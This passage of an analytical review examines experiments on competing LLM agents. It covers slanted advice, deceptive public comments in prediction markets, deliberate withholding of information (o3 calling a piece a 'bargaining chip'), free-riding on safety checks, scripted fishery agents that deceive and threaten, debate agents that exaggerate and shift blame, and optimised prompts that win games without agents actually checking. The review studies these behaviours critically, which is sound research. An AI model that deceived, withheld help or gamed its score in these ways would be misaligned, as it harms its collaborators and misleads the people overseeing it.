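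Competing agents followed their own advice more often than cooperating agents did, which the researchers take as a sign that competing agents are more committed to their own plans. It is also some evidence that they weren't bluffing. Everyone can see what an agent recommends to itself, so an agent could try to mislead its rivals by announcing that it was taking one job, waiting for them to move away from another, and then taking that other job. An agent that did this would often go against its own advice.

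Advice can steer a rival only if the rival follows it. The mixed results don't settle whether agents follow others' advice, partly because an agent can match advice by chance. If four advisers name four different jobs out of 12, an agent that picks a job at random will match one of them a third of the time.

There is better evidence that the discussion affected what agents did. Without the discussion, the average number of actual collisions in the competitive condition rose from 12.8 per run to 21.0. Some of that increase came from the larger models staying active for longer once they no longer had to pay for the discussion. Even so, the discussion probably helped competing agents avoid collisions. An agent that announces its job and suggests different ones to its rivals helps both itself and them.

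### What steering a rival is worth

In the earlier example, agents A and B each solve a medium job half the time. If A persuades B to leave the job to A, A's expected points rise from 187.5 to 250.

If a third agent, C, would also have taken the job, each of the three could expect only about 146, and sending both rivals away would be worth about 104 to A. The table shows what happens if the rivals follow different kinds of advice, ignoring the cost of writing tokens.

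| What B and C do | A expects | B expects | C expects | Would the advice count as a recommended collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join A on its medium job | 146 | 146 | 146 | No |
| Take two other medium jobs, one each | 250 | 250 | 250 | No |
| Share one other medium job | 250 | 187.5 | 187.5 | Yes |
| Take two hard jobs, which each solves one time in ten | 250 | 80 | 80 | No |

A gets the same benefit in the last three rows, because it only needs B and C to stay off its job. An agent that cares only about its own energy therefore has no reason to prefer advice that makes them collide over advice that sends them to separate jobs, which is what a helpful agent would recommend. Only an agent that gains from its rivals' losses should go out of its way to recommend a collision, and the competitive prompt didn't instruct A to seek those losses.

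So the measure misses the advice that a purely self-interested agent would most naturally give, and the advice it does detect brings such an agent no extra benefit. It also misses the most damaging advice in the table, which sends each rival to a job that is too hard for it. Such a job can sound attractive because it pays 800.

Recommending a collision can even be good advice. The version with six jobs a day has only two medium jobs. If A keeps one for itself, B and C can share the other and expect 187.5 each. If an easy job, which pays 200, would earn either of them 160 on average, each does better by sharing the medium job. A can then honestly recommend that they share. The advice is still self-serving, because A has kept the best position for itself when the same reasoning would have supported leaving it to another agent.

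A collision can also benefit the whole group. If two agents each solve a particular hard job half the time, their expected total is 600 when both attempt it, but 560 when one takes an easy job worth 160 instead. An agent in the cooperative condition might therefore recommend a collision to help the group.

There is a little evidence on whether agents sent each other to jobs that were too hard. In the competitive baseline, hard jobs made up 38% of attempts with discussion and 20% without. The shares in the cooperative condition were similar, at 36% and 22.5%. Hansen and colleagues suggest that discussion might help agents to plan, or that agents might be more ambitious for others than for themselves. Encouraging a rival to attempt hard jobs could help to eliminate it, but most of the effect probably has nothing to do with competition, since it also appeared when agents were cooperating.

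### Selfish advice or careless advice

The researchers say that agents may have used the discussion to benefit themselves or to make others less efficient. Their comparison of the two objectives partly supports this, because something about the competitive condition led agents to recommend collisions more often, but it doesn't establish that the agents were trying to steer anyone.

To advise five agents well, the adviser has to spread them across 12 jobs while allowing for what each is good at. A small model can easily assign the same job twice by mistake, whether it is cooperating or competing. In the cooperative condition, it has reason to get the whole schedule right because the group's total depends on it. A competing agent has much less reason to take care over its rivals' assignments once it has chosen its own job, so it could recommend more collisions simply because it stopped thinking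 about those assignments sooner.

These models also didn't respond much to some of their incentives. Removing the extra energy charge for larger models halves the energy per token for a 4-billion-parameter model and cuts it by two-thirds for the 9-billion-parameter one. Dividing an agent's daily energy use by its energy per token gives a rough estimate of how much it wrote. In the competitive condition, Qwen3.5-9B wrote about 10,000 tokens a day at the higher rate and 10,200 at the lower one, while Nemotron wrote about 3,500 and 3,700. The prompt told the agents how much energy each token used, and Qwen3.5-9B was using energy fast enough to be out of the game in five days. An agent that doesn't write less in that situation may not be calculating how to mislead its rivals either.

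Another difficulty is that the researchers reported recommended collisions as raw counts, which depend on how many agents give advice and what else they could recommend. An agent that recommends a donation isn't recommending a job, and agents donated far more in the cooperative condition. This alone could reduce the count there.

The version without the extra cost for larger models avoids that problem. All five agents stayed active throughout, and none donated in either condition. The number of actual collisions was almost the same, at 19.2 per run in the competitive condition and 20.0 in the cooperative one. If competing agents had often succeeded in steering rivals into collisions, the competitive figure should have been higher. They may still have tried to do so with advice that their rivals ignored.

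Each condition had five runs, and each model supplied only one agent per run, so a single model that tended to repeat jobs could account for much of a total. The mix of advisers also differed, because the two larger models dropped out earlier in the competitive baseline than in the cooperative one. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that five seeds are few and that different wording could change the results considerably. The two objectives differed in emphasis as well as meaning. The cooperative prompt put "TOTAL" and "ALL" in capitals, which might have made the agents more careful about everyone's assignments.

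Researchers could separate selfishness from carelessness by having agents give advice on days when they couldn't take a job themselves. An agent that had been protecting its own job would then have no reason to slant its advice, whereas a careless one would go on recommending collisions. Researchers could also ask each agent privately what its rival's best option was and compare the answer with what it told the rival.

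### Traders who were told to think ahead

If agents choose their messages strategically, telling them to think ahead should change what they say. Galanis (2026) tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, using a prediction market, where people or programs trade shares that pay out if an event happens. The traders gave each other information rather than recommendations, but they faced a similar choice about how much to help a rival.

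In each market, three agents traded on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed a threshold. A Yes share paid 1 if they did and nothing otherwise. Each agent had some private information, and together the three always had enough to work out the answer. There were four puzzles of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, each agent was told whether sales in one of three countries had passed a target, and the answer was Yes if at least two had.

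The agents took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. They traded with an automatic market maker, a formula that raises the price of Yes shares as agents buy them. An agent that considers only the current round does best by moving the price to its estimate of the probability of Yes. In the easiest puzzle, for example, the first trader might know that sales in its country passed the target. The answer can then be No only if both other countries missed it, which has a probability of one in four, so the trader should move the price to 0.75. The next trader can infer from that price what the first one knows.

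An agent that will trade again may have reason to hide what it knows, because it could profit later from the others' mistakes. For given opening and closing prices, the three agents' profits add up to a fixed amount, so one can earn more only if the others together earn less.

In half of the markets, the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future. In the other half, it told them to maximise their total payoff over all rounds and to consider how each trade would affect the others' beliefs. Agents also wrote a private justification for every trade, which they could reread in later rounds. In half of the markets, they could also add a public comment.

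Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets and then another 1,728 with one change to the prompt. The agents came from eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which he combined into twelve teams. He compared each agent's public and private text by their overlap in wording and their difference in length, which he treated as a measure of hoarding information. He also compared them by having Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment truthfully revealed what the agent knew, withheld it or stated the opposite.

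The instruction to think ahead had almost no effect, and it didn't detectably change the overlap in wording. The table below shows its other results next to those for the factors that did make a difference. The last column shows how the odds of a more deceptive comment changed, on a scale that runs from telling the truth to withholding to lying.

| Comparison | Change in the gap between private and public text | Odds of a more deceptive comment |
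|---|---|---|
| Told to think ahead, rather than only about this round | 1.6 words wider | 1.01 times as high |
| Told the results of the earlier markets | 14.9 words wider | 2.4 times as high |
| Hardest puzzle, rather than the easiest | 5.7 words wider | 3.9 times as high |
| Round 3, rather than round 1 | 25.1 words narrower | 0.5 times as high |

The estimated effect on deception is near zero, and the sample was large enough to make a large effect unlikely. The published standard error is compatible with a change in the odds of between about −12% and +17%, though the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the calculation doesn't allow for similarities between markets with the same team. In three-round markets, the instruction had little opportunity to change behaviour, since each agent traded only once. But it didn't detectably change deception in nine-round markets either,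 where each agent traded three times, although the gap in length widened by about 2.6 words.

The agents generally held back, averaging 83.5 words in their private text and 40 in their public comments. This is weak evidence of hoarding, because an honest agent would probably also write more when it had to justify a decision than when it could just leave a comment, so the changes in the gap are more informative than its size.

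#### Why the instruction did so little

The agents may have been unable to carry out a plan, or they may have been unwilling to deceive. Galanis notes that the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but the timing of the agents' comments suggests that they had trouble planning. After its last trade, an agent loses nothing by telling the truth. In a nine-round market, the three agents make their last trades in rounds 7, 8 and 9, so an agent that had planned its concealment could stop concealing in those rounds.

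Comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9. A market could last three, six or nine rounds, and the agents seem to have treated each of these rounds as a possible ending. Comments became more truthful in round 6 even in nine-round markets, when all three agents still had another trade to make. The first and second traders became little or no more truthful at their own last trades. The third trader always acts in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern might instead come from its place in the order. Neither explanation involves an agent planning around the number of trades it has left.

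Agents may also have had little to gain from deceptive comments. An agent that trades honestly reveals much of its information through the price, as the first trader does when it moves the price to 0.75. Allowing public comments had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final prices, so it is unclear whether the deception hurt anyone.

#### What did change the messages

The agents concealed more in difficult puzzles. They might have been protecting information that was harder to infer from the price, or they might have been confused. An agent that can't work out what its information means is likely to write a vague comment, which the judge could count as withholding.

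Before trading in the second set of markets, the agents read a summary of the first set's results. From it they learned how intelligent they were compared with their rivals, according to a published index, and that more intelligent agents earned higher profits. They also learned which position in the trading order was the most profitable, and that public comments had no effect on the market's accuracy. The summary did not change the payoffs, but deception rose sharply.

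It's hard to know which part of the summary was responsible. Comparing the agents with their rivals could have made the market seem more like a contest. The statement about comments could have persuaded them that sharing information was pointless. The agents might also have written longer private justifications because they had the results to discuss, which would widen the gap in length without any hoarding, but that wouldn't explain why the judge found the public comments more deceptive. The second set also ran after the first rather than alongside it, though with the same model versions.

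These results are consistent with the Energy Society, because the two experiments changed different things. The traders' two instructions were both selfish and differed only in how far ahead the agent should look. Hansen and colleagues changed whose energy an agent should maximise. Agents could advise rivals less carefully when they have no stake in the rivals' success, and still be unable to plan a deception over several rounds.

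The market results weaken the stronger claim that agents in the Energy Society used advice strategically. The market agents showed no sign of planning their messages, even though several ran on considerably more capable models than the Energy Society agents, whose models had 4 to 9 billion parameters. The effect of the summary also shows how much agents' messages can depend on parts of a prompt that don't alter their payoffs. Repeating the Energy Society with several wordings of each objective would show whether the recommended collisions depend on the incentive itself or on how the prompt describes it.

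## Withholding information and effort

An agent can also hold a rival back by not answering its request. This is the easiest way for an agent to favour itself. Sabotage in the Energy Society used up a day's work and slanted advice took at least a message, but silence takes no action and saves the tokens a reply would have used. Under the payoff condition, withholding is therefore worthwhile for even the smallest gain.

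Silence is also hard to fault, because the agent may have overlooked the request, expected another agent to answer it or planned to reply in the next round. Delay is even harder to fault, because the rival does get what it asked for, but too late to use it.

An agent owes a mere competitor no help, so researchers mostly study withholding among agents that share a task. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case as one in which an agent in a cooperative pipeline knows something the others need and omits, distorts or fabricates details to improve its own payoff. Omission is the safest of these for the agent because it leaves no false statement to find.

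### An experiment in which helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents help each other when they have no obvious reason to withhold information. Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. At the start, each holds some of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. Agents keep a copy of any piece they send.

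Submitting a task earns the agent $10,000 and brings it a new task. Sending information neither earns nor costs the sender anything, so a purely selfish agent would be indifferent between helping and not helping. The researchers told every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others. An agent that followed these instructions would send everything anyone asked for.

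The best policy is to ask every holder for each missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit a task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 in 20 rounds. A program that followed the policy averaged 204, which serves as the ceiling.

The researchers ran each of eight models five times, using the same model for all ten agents in a run. The response rate in the table is truthful replies as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because agents sometimes volunteer information.

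| Model | Tasks completed, as a share of the ceiling | Response rate | Share of ready tasks that agents submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | 11% |

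Surprisingly, OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a smaller and weaker model. The researchers found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its results. However, eight models are too few to rule one out, and the best performer was also a strong model. All eight date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

Even occasional failures to answer requests make a task much harder to complete, because it needs all four pieces. If each request succeeded 60% of the time, an agent that lacked all four would get them at the first attempt only 13% of the time. But response rate clearly isn't the only factor, since GPT-5-mini answered a smaller share of requests than o3 and still completed more than twice as many tasks.

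### Unwilling or unable

An agent that doesn't help may be unwilling or just bad at the job. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the requests, and the agents only had to reply and submit tasks. In another, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
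|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When the system handled the replies, o3 completed 95% of the possible tasks, so it could evidently ask for information and use it. It completed only 15% when the system handled the requests, so its trouble was in replying. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied well enough but was poor at asking.

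The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose to withhold. The results for the last two don't quite fit that conclusion. Automating the requests cut o3-mini's output from 50% of the ceiling to 17%, and GPT-5-mini's from 39% to 19%. Better requests alone shouldn't make a group less productive, so the automation must have changed something else. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests in this version (65%, up from 45%), but it submitted only 70% of its ready tasks, down from 95%. The system may have swamped the agents with messages, since it repeated every outstanding request each round to everyone who held the piece. When several agents held the same piece, each might also have left the reply to another.

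### What the agents wrote before acting

Each agent recorded its private thoughts every round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these thoughts for phrases that suggested deliberate withholding. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, leverage or bargaining chips, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out remarks about waiting for replies, which are often innocent.

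By this count, 39.3% of o3's thoughts contained hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 2.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent planned to keep a piece because it "will be a great bargaining chip". The rules did not mention trade, yet o3 and GPT-5-mini treated information as something to trade. In a sample mid-game record, an agent answers an urgent request with "What can you offer in exchange?"

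o3's thoughts support the charge of deliberate withholding, though private reasoning is limited evidence. o3-mini's thoughts count against it, because only 0.1% of them contained hard defection. However, not all of the thoughts come from the runs in the tables above. In the runs that supplied its thoughts, o3-mini completed about 27 tasks on average, compared with 103 in the normal game. This strengthens the evidence against deliberate withholding, because o3-mini did very badly in those runs with almost no sign that it meant to.

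Searching for phrases also produces errors. The word "leverage" counted as defection wherever it appeared, but an agent can write that it will leverage a colleague's data without planning to withhold anything. Some of o3's reluctance may also have come from a misunderstanding. One o3 agent decided to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always kept their copies. The sample prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't state that they keep it. An agent could have learned that it kept its copy by checking its holdings after sending something, but one that didn't check would have had a reason to hold back that the researchers never intended.

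### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. They gave agents an explicit protocol (request what you need, send what others request, submit when ready). They paid a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earns. And they hid the board that showed every agent's revenue, which might have encouraged agents to compare themselves. The table shows the change in completed tasks.

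| Model | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The researchers interpret the protocol as addressing inability and the bonus as addressing unwillingness. Only o3's results fit this interpretation neatly. GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so it addresses unwillingness too.

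The bonus for helping nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but raised its response rate only from 60% to 69%. The bonus paid nothing for submitting tasks, yet the share of ready tasks that o3 submitted rose from 45% to 77%, so it seems to have changed how the agents approached the whole game.

Hiding the revenues is the change most relevant to competition, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers removed public system messages and each agent's record of its earlier thoughts along with the revenue board. GPT-5-mini may have improved because it no longer saw a ranking, or because it no longer reread its plans to bargain. Claude Sonnet 4's losses and o3's gains were small relative to the variation between runs.

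Rewarding disclosure during training has had mixed results. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports that, on a test called HiddenBench, three small models shared more of their private information, and shared it earlier, after such training. But across HiddenBench and two other sets of tasks, the rate of withholding, measured with a standard checklist of multi-agent failures, was 18.5% before training and 18.7% after. Agents became less likely to ignore what other agents told them.

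### What this implies about competition

In the experiment on free help, some models withheld a good deal even though the agents had a common goal and no agent earned more when another earned less. The experiment had no competitive version, so it doesn't show that competition makes agents withhold. An experimenter who sees rivals ignoring each other's requests therefore can't attribute all of it to rivalry, and needs a matched comparison to measure how much the competitive incentive adds.

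A preference for earning more than its colleagues would explain some of o3's behaviour. A piece is worth on average a quarter of a task, or $2,500, to the agent that receives it. Sending one raises the average earnings of the sender's nine colleagues by about $278, so an agent that gives any weight to its lead over them (λ > 0) has a reason to refuse. A $1,000 bonus outweighs that reason even at λ = 1. The large effect of the bonus on o3 is consistent with this explanation, but it is equally consistent with o3 being indifferent and needing some reason to act, or taking the bonus as a hint about what the company wanted.

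Withholding information may also have seemed useful for bargaining, a benefit that the payoff formula leaves out. A single reply earns the sender nothing, but the agents needed each other's information throughout the 20 rounds. When agents give only in exchange, one can trade a piece it holds for a piece it lacks. However, every agent in a run used the same model, so an o3 agent that waited for an offer was often facing nine others that were inclined to do the same.

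Instructions to behave well may not be enough in settings that do reward selfish strategies. Huang and colleagues tested agents in several situations with scarce resources or repeated interactions, and found that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed when exploitation was still rewarded and nothing in the environment prevented it. One risk they examine is that agents pick the easy tasks when capacity is tight and leave the demanding ones to others.

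### When helping has a price

Effort usually takes time or other resources, which gives an agent an ordinary selfish reason to hold back. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) illustrates this with a member of a six-person team who could put in five extra hours. The member would spend all five hours but get only a sixth of the benefit, so a selfish member won't do the work unless it is worth more than 30 hours to the team. This free-riding can be hard to see because the member may still do the job, but carelessly, for example by approving a colleague's work after a quick glance.

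*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned the problem into a game. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for the temptation to skimp on effort that others can't observe. In the basic version, two agents each have a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't check its own case, but it can pay 0.10 to check the other agent's and then post a warning. Checking also uses the turn in which it could have earned 0.35 by answering an easy question, so helping costs 0.45 in all. Each agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly in its own case. If both choose correctly, they also share a prize, worth 0.50 each if split equally. Without a warning, an agent will tend to choose the unsafe option, because it looks best.

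#### The predicted switching point

To find out how closely agents follow their own interest, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that made the agent's choice decisive. If the agent checked, the team won the prize. If it took the easy question, the team lost it. He then varied the agent's share of the prize, α, and the fee for checking, k. The whole prize is worth 1, so a selfish agent should check only if

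α > 0.35 + k

With the usual fee of 0.10, the switching point is a 45% share of the prize, below which a selfish agent should let the team fail. An agent that would receive 30% would have to give up 0.45 to gain 0.30. If it lets the team fail, the two agents together lose a prize of 1 to save 0.45.

The test covered nine fees and 3,015 decisions per model. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started checking within 0.013 of the predicted share, compared with 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when the share was 0.05 below the point where checking becomes worthwhile, checked 69% of the time at that point, and always checked when the share was 0.05 above it.

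Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had no switching point, because they checked more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable 5 paid to check in 98% of the decisions where doing so lost it money. When asked which choice paid more, it answered correctly every time, so it had not misread the payoffs. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option.

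Opus 4.8 is the odd case. It checked only 15% of the time when its share was slightly too small to make checking profitable, but in 46% of all the decisions where checking lost it money. It must have checked more often when its share was far too small than when it was slightly too small. A small average error in the switching point can evidently hide behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain.

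The test gave each agent a private payoff to pursue, and Sol pursued it, so its precision is not evidence of a selfish character either. The result shows that a capable model can work out exactly when helping no longer increases its own payoff, and that it will stop helping at that point if its instructions lead it to.

#### The full game

Two real agents face a harder choice, because checking leaves each one worse off unless the other checks too. With a fee between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. At a fee of 0.20, for instance, each agent earns 0.45 if both check and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that stops checking while the other continues earns 0.50.

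Sol still checked 78% of the time at that fee, and Opus 4.8 checked 53% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, found near-universal defection in labelled games where models were told to maximise their own points. Malenfant scores the full game by the group's average payoff, so Sol may have been trying to raise the joint score. Sol's rate fell to 4% at a fee of 0.40, where even mutual checking is worse than mutual neglect.

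Fable 5 helped at almost any fee when its partner was a script, but in the full game it checked 56% of the time when checking was free and only 6% of the time at a fee of 0.15. A model's willingness to help in one setting is apparently a poor guide to what it will do in another, even when the payoffs are similar.

#### Larger groups

With more than two agents, each checks the case of the next agent in a ring, and the team wins only if every agent chooses correctly. The table shows the results at a fee of 0.10.

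| Number of agents | Sol: agents that checked | Sol: teams that won | Opus 4.8: agents that checked | Opus 4.8: teams that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 31% |
| 5 | 97% | 87% | 38% | 2% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 15% | 0% |

The same incentive gets weaker as the group grows, because a single lapse loses the prize for everyone. With an equal split, an agent gives up 0.45 to check and receives 0.50 only if all the others check too. It therefore avoids an expected loss only if the chance that they all check is at least 90%. In a group of ten, that requires each of the other nine to check about 99% of the time.

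A cautious selfish agent would therefore retreat to the easy question, as Opus 4.8 did, even without ill will towards the group. Sol checked more often than a selfish agent would. When 96% of agents check, the chance that nine others all do so is about 69%, so the expected benefit of checking is 0.35, less than the agent gives up by checking. Sol's teams lost more often in large groups mainly because small individual failure rates add up.

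Group size didn't affect every model in the same way. Nemotron-3 Ultra checked 37% of the time in pairs and 44% in groups of ten. Muse Spark 1.1's rate fell from 48% to 18%, but many of its answers broke the required format. The game counts an unreadable answer as a failure to check, so some of the model's apparent free-riding was due to formatting errors.

Results from smaller models show even more clearly that an agent's failure to help need not be selfish. Gemma-2-2B paid for a check in 78% of its opportunities, but in only 9% of opportunities did it send a correct warning and the recipient choose correctly. An agent that has already paid for the information saves almost nothing by withholding it. More likely, the agent failed to write a usable warning or the recipient failed to use it.

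#### Teams that succeed without the effort

Rewarding the team for winning doesn't necessarily produce more effort. Malenfant automatically optimised the agents' prompts to raise their game score. Muse Spark 1.1's teams went from winning 22% of games to winning all of them, while the share of agents that checked fell from 51% to almost zero. The optimised prompts instructed agents to avoid the option that looked best, which was always the unsafe one in those games. When Malenfant broke that pattern, teams with the same prompts won only 12.5% of games, and when he reversed it they won none. A supervisor who watched only the original results would not have noticed that the agents had almost stopped checking.

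He then designed another method that credits a check only if making it leads to a better outcome than skipping it, across several versions of a case that look identical to the agents. With prompts from this method, Muse's agents checked every time and won every game under all three patterns. Opus 4.8 did the same, but weaker models still made mistakes when passing on warnings or acting on them.

### Agents instructed to take too much

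In a shared fishery, an agent withholds effort by not limiting its catch. An agent that leaves fish in the water catches less, but everyone benefits from the surviving stock. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) examined how much damage one unrestrained agent does in such a setting, and distinguished six uncooperative behaviours.

| Behaviour | What the agent does |
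|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its share, often under cover of polite language |
| Strategic deception | Makes cooperative promises while planning to break them |
| Threat | Threatens the others to make them give up resources |
| Punishment | Harms rule-breakers or competitors, even at its own expense |
| First-mover advantage | Acts early so that the others have to accept worse terms |
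| Panic buying | Takes too much because it fears that the others will do so first |

All of this behaviour was prompted. In each simulation, one of the four agents had detailed instructions to be uncooperative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for a given behaviour, discarded those that broke the rules, and chose the best of the rest, judging them partly on how persuasive they were and how hard they would be to detect. It revised the plan after every round. The template for the greedy agent included the words "Be Openly Selfish", and the one for the threatening agent specified a catch of 25 units a month.

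When all four agents cooperated, groups running on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini made the resource last all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, it lasted an average of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds respectively. The difference was smaller for weaker models because they managed the resource badly even when every agent cooperated. Groups running on Mistral-7B exhausted it after about one round whether or not any agent had instructions to misbehave.

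Groups with a greedy agent or one that moved first destroyed the resource fastest. Groups lasted longer with a deceptive agent, and longest with a punishing one, which cooperated until another agent broke the rules. The selfish agent doesn't necessarily gain much from the damage. In one sample plan, a greedy agent's forecast catch totalled 145 units before the stock ran out in round 7. In a cooperative group running on GPT-4.1-mini, each agent caught 120 units over the 12 rounds, and the fishery survived.

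These results measure how fragile a group is when one member follows a selfish script, but they don't estimate how often an agent would adopt such a script by itself. The damage depended on how thoroughly the script was prepared. In tests of the planning method on the fishery, a single unchecked plan left the group's overall health score at 51% of its cooperative level, while the full procedure of selecting and revising plans lowered it to 16%.

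## Exaggerated claims in debates and markets

An agent can do its work, share what it knows and still favour itself in how it describes the result. Whether exaggeration pays depends on what the reward measures. An agent that earns points for correct answers gains nothing by praising them. If it earns points when a judge, customer or voter picks it over a rival, it gains from anything that makes its work look better, true or not. Overstating is worthwhile when

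(rise in the chance of winning) × (value of winning) > (chance of getting caught) × (loss if caught)

Like slanted advice, exaggerating takes no extra turn. If nobody can check the claim, the right-hand side is zero, and even a tiny rise in the chance of winning is enough to make exaggerating worthwhile. Puffery, such as calling a proposal visionary, is the extreme case because no amount of checking can refute it, whereas a client can eventually discover that a promised delivery date was false. When every bidder exaggerates, the client learns little from any of them, but a bidder that stops will look worse than the others.

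Competition can lead agents to exaggerate in three ways. An agent can find out from its prompt that it is in a contest, or that a false claim would be rewarded. Training can reinforce the messages that won, which changes the model itself. Selection can replace losing agents with copies of the winners. Rewriting a prompt removes whatever the prompt caused, but a trained habit can survive a new prompt, and selection can favour exaggeration even among agents that don't know they are competing.

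### A debate with one survivor

*The Hunger Game Debate* examines the effect of a prompt on a group of agents working on a task over several rounds. In each round, every agent reads all the earlier proposals, and the agents simultaneously write new ones. They have neutral names such as "Agent A" and no assigned personalities.

In the competitive version, the prompt describes the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner. An agent wins only if an evaluator adopts its proposal, and the loser gets nothing and is "removed from the platform". The same prompt also tells agents that completing the task comes first. The researchers describe the resulting aim as a weighted sum:

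reward = (task weight × quality of the proposal) + (contest weight × success against rivals)

The contest weight is zero in an ordinary debate. The formula only describes what the agents might be pursuing. The researchers didn't train the agents on it, so the contest had to come from the wording of the prompt.

A language model scored each proposal for four behaviours: puffery, an incendiary tone (stirring up fear or anger instead of arguing), aggressiveness (belittling opponents) and sycophancy (flattering the judge or the other agents). The over-competition score summarises all four.

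The three tasks were BrowseComp-Plus, which asks difficult search questions that have a correct answer, Researchy Questions, which calls for a research proposal on an open-ended question, and Persuasion, which calls for a short essay defending a position on a social issue. The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows this group's results, including those from a version with a fair judge. The quality column gives accuracy for the search task and factuality for the other two.

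| Task | Version | Over-competition score | Quality | Cases of topic drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ordinary debate | 0.07 | 0.24 | 14.7% |
| Search | One survivor | 0.19 | 0.20 | 30.0% |
| Search | One survivor, fair judge | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Research proposal | Ordinary debate | 0.25 | 0.28 | 25.4% |
| Research proposal | One survivor | 1.15 | 0.10 | 17.5% |
| Research proposal | One survivor, fair judge | 0.55 | 0.21 | 5.4% |
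| Persuasion | Ordinary debate | 0.27 | 0.50 | 14.7% |
| Persuasion | One survivor | 1.18 | 0.26 | 80.7% |
| Persuasion | One survivor, fair judge | 0.71 | 0.36 | 9.1% |

The survival prompt raised the over-competition score on every task, but far more on the two open-ended ones. The score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasion, compared with 0.07 to 0.19 on search. The researchers also measured factuality by splitting each answer into individual claims, searching the web for evidence and having a model rate each claim as false, partly true or true. Factuality on persuasion fell from 0.50 to 0.26, so a smaller share of the agents' claims was true, in addition to their style being more boastful.

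The effect on search accuracy was small, and the evidence on topic drift is mixed. The researchers describe a consistent shift away from the topic, but drift fell on the research proposals. Their published formula also counts any statistically significant trend in how closely the answers match the topic, whether the answers moved away from it or towards it.

The researchers suggest that open-ended tasks leave more room for over-competition because they have no correct answer for the agents to converge on. The inequality predicts this, since an essay, unlike a search answer, usually can't turn out to be wrong. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A persuasive essay invites emotional language, and agents trying harder to win might use more of it even if they expected someone to check their facts. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only whether the agents expect a check.

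Puffery increased the most, followed by incendiary tone and then aggressiveness, while sycophancy stayed low. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted the most, and Claude Opus 4 was the most incendiary. When the researchers added six other highly ranked models to make a group of ten, over-competition scores were lower on every task (0.11, 0.89 and 0.92), but this may be only because the new members were more restrained. GPT-5, for instance, was among the strongest models and exaggerated relatively little, so general ability did not predict this behaviour well.

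After the debates, the researchers told each agent that it had won and, separately, that it had lost, regardless of the real result, and asked why it had competed so hard. An agent's explanation could depend on the result it was told, even though its conduct in the debate was the same. When told it had won, o3 blamed its own choices in 61% of cases and the rules in 7%. When told it had lost, it blamed the rules in 86%. Grok 4 changed its account in the same way, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 blamed themselves more often when told they had lost.

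#### What the judges changed

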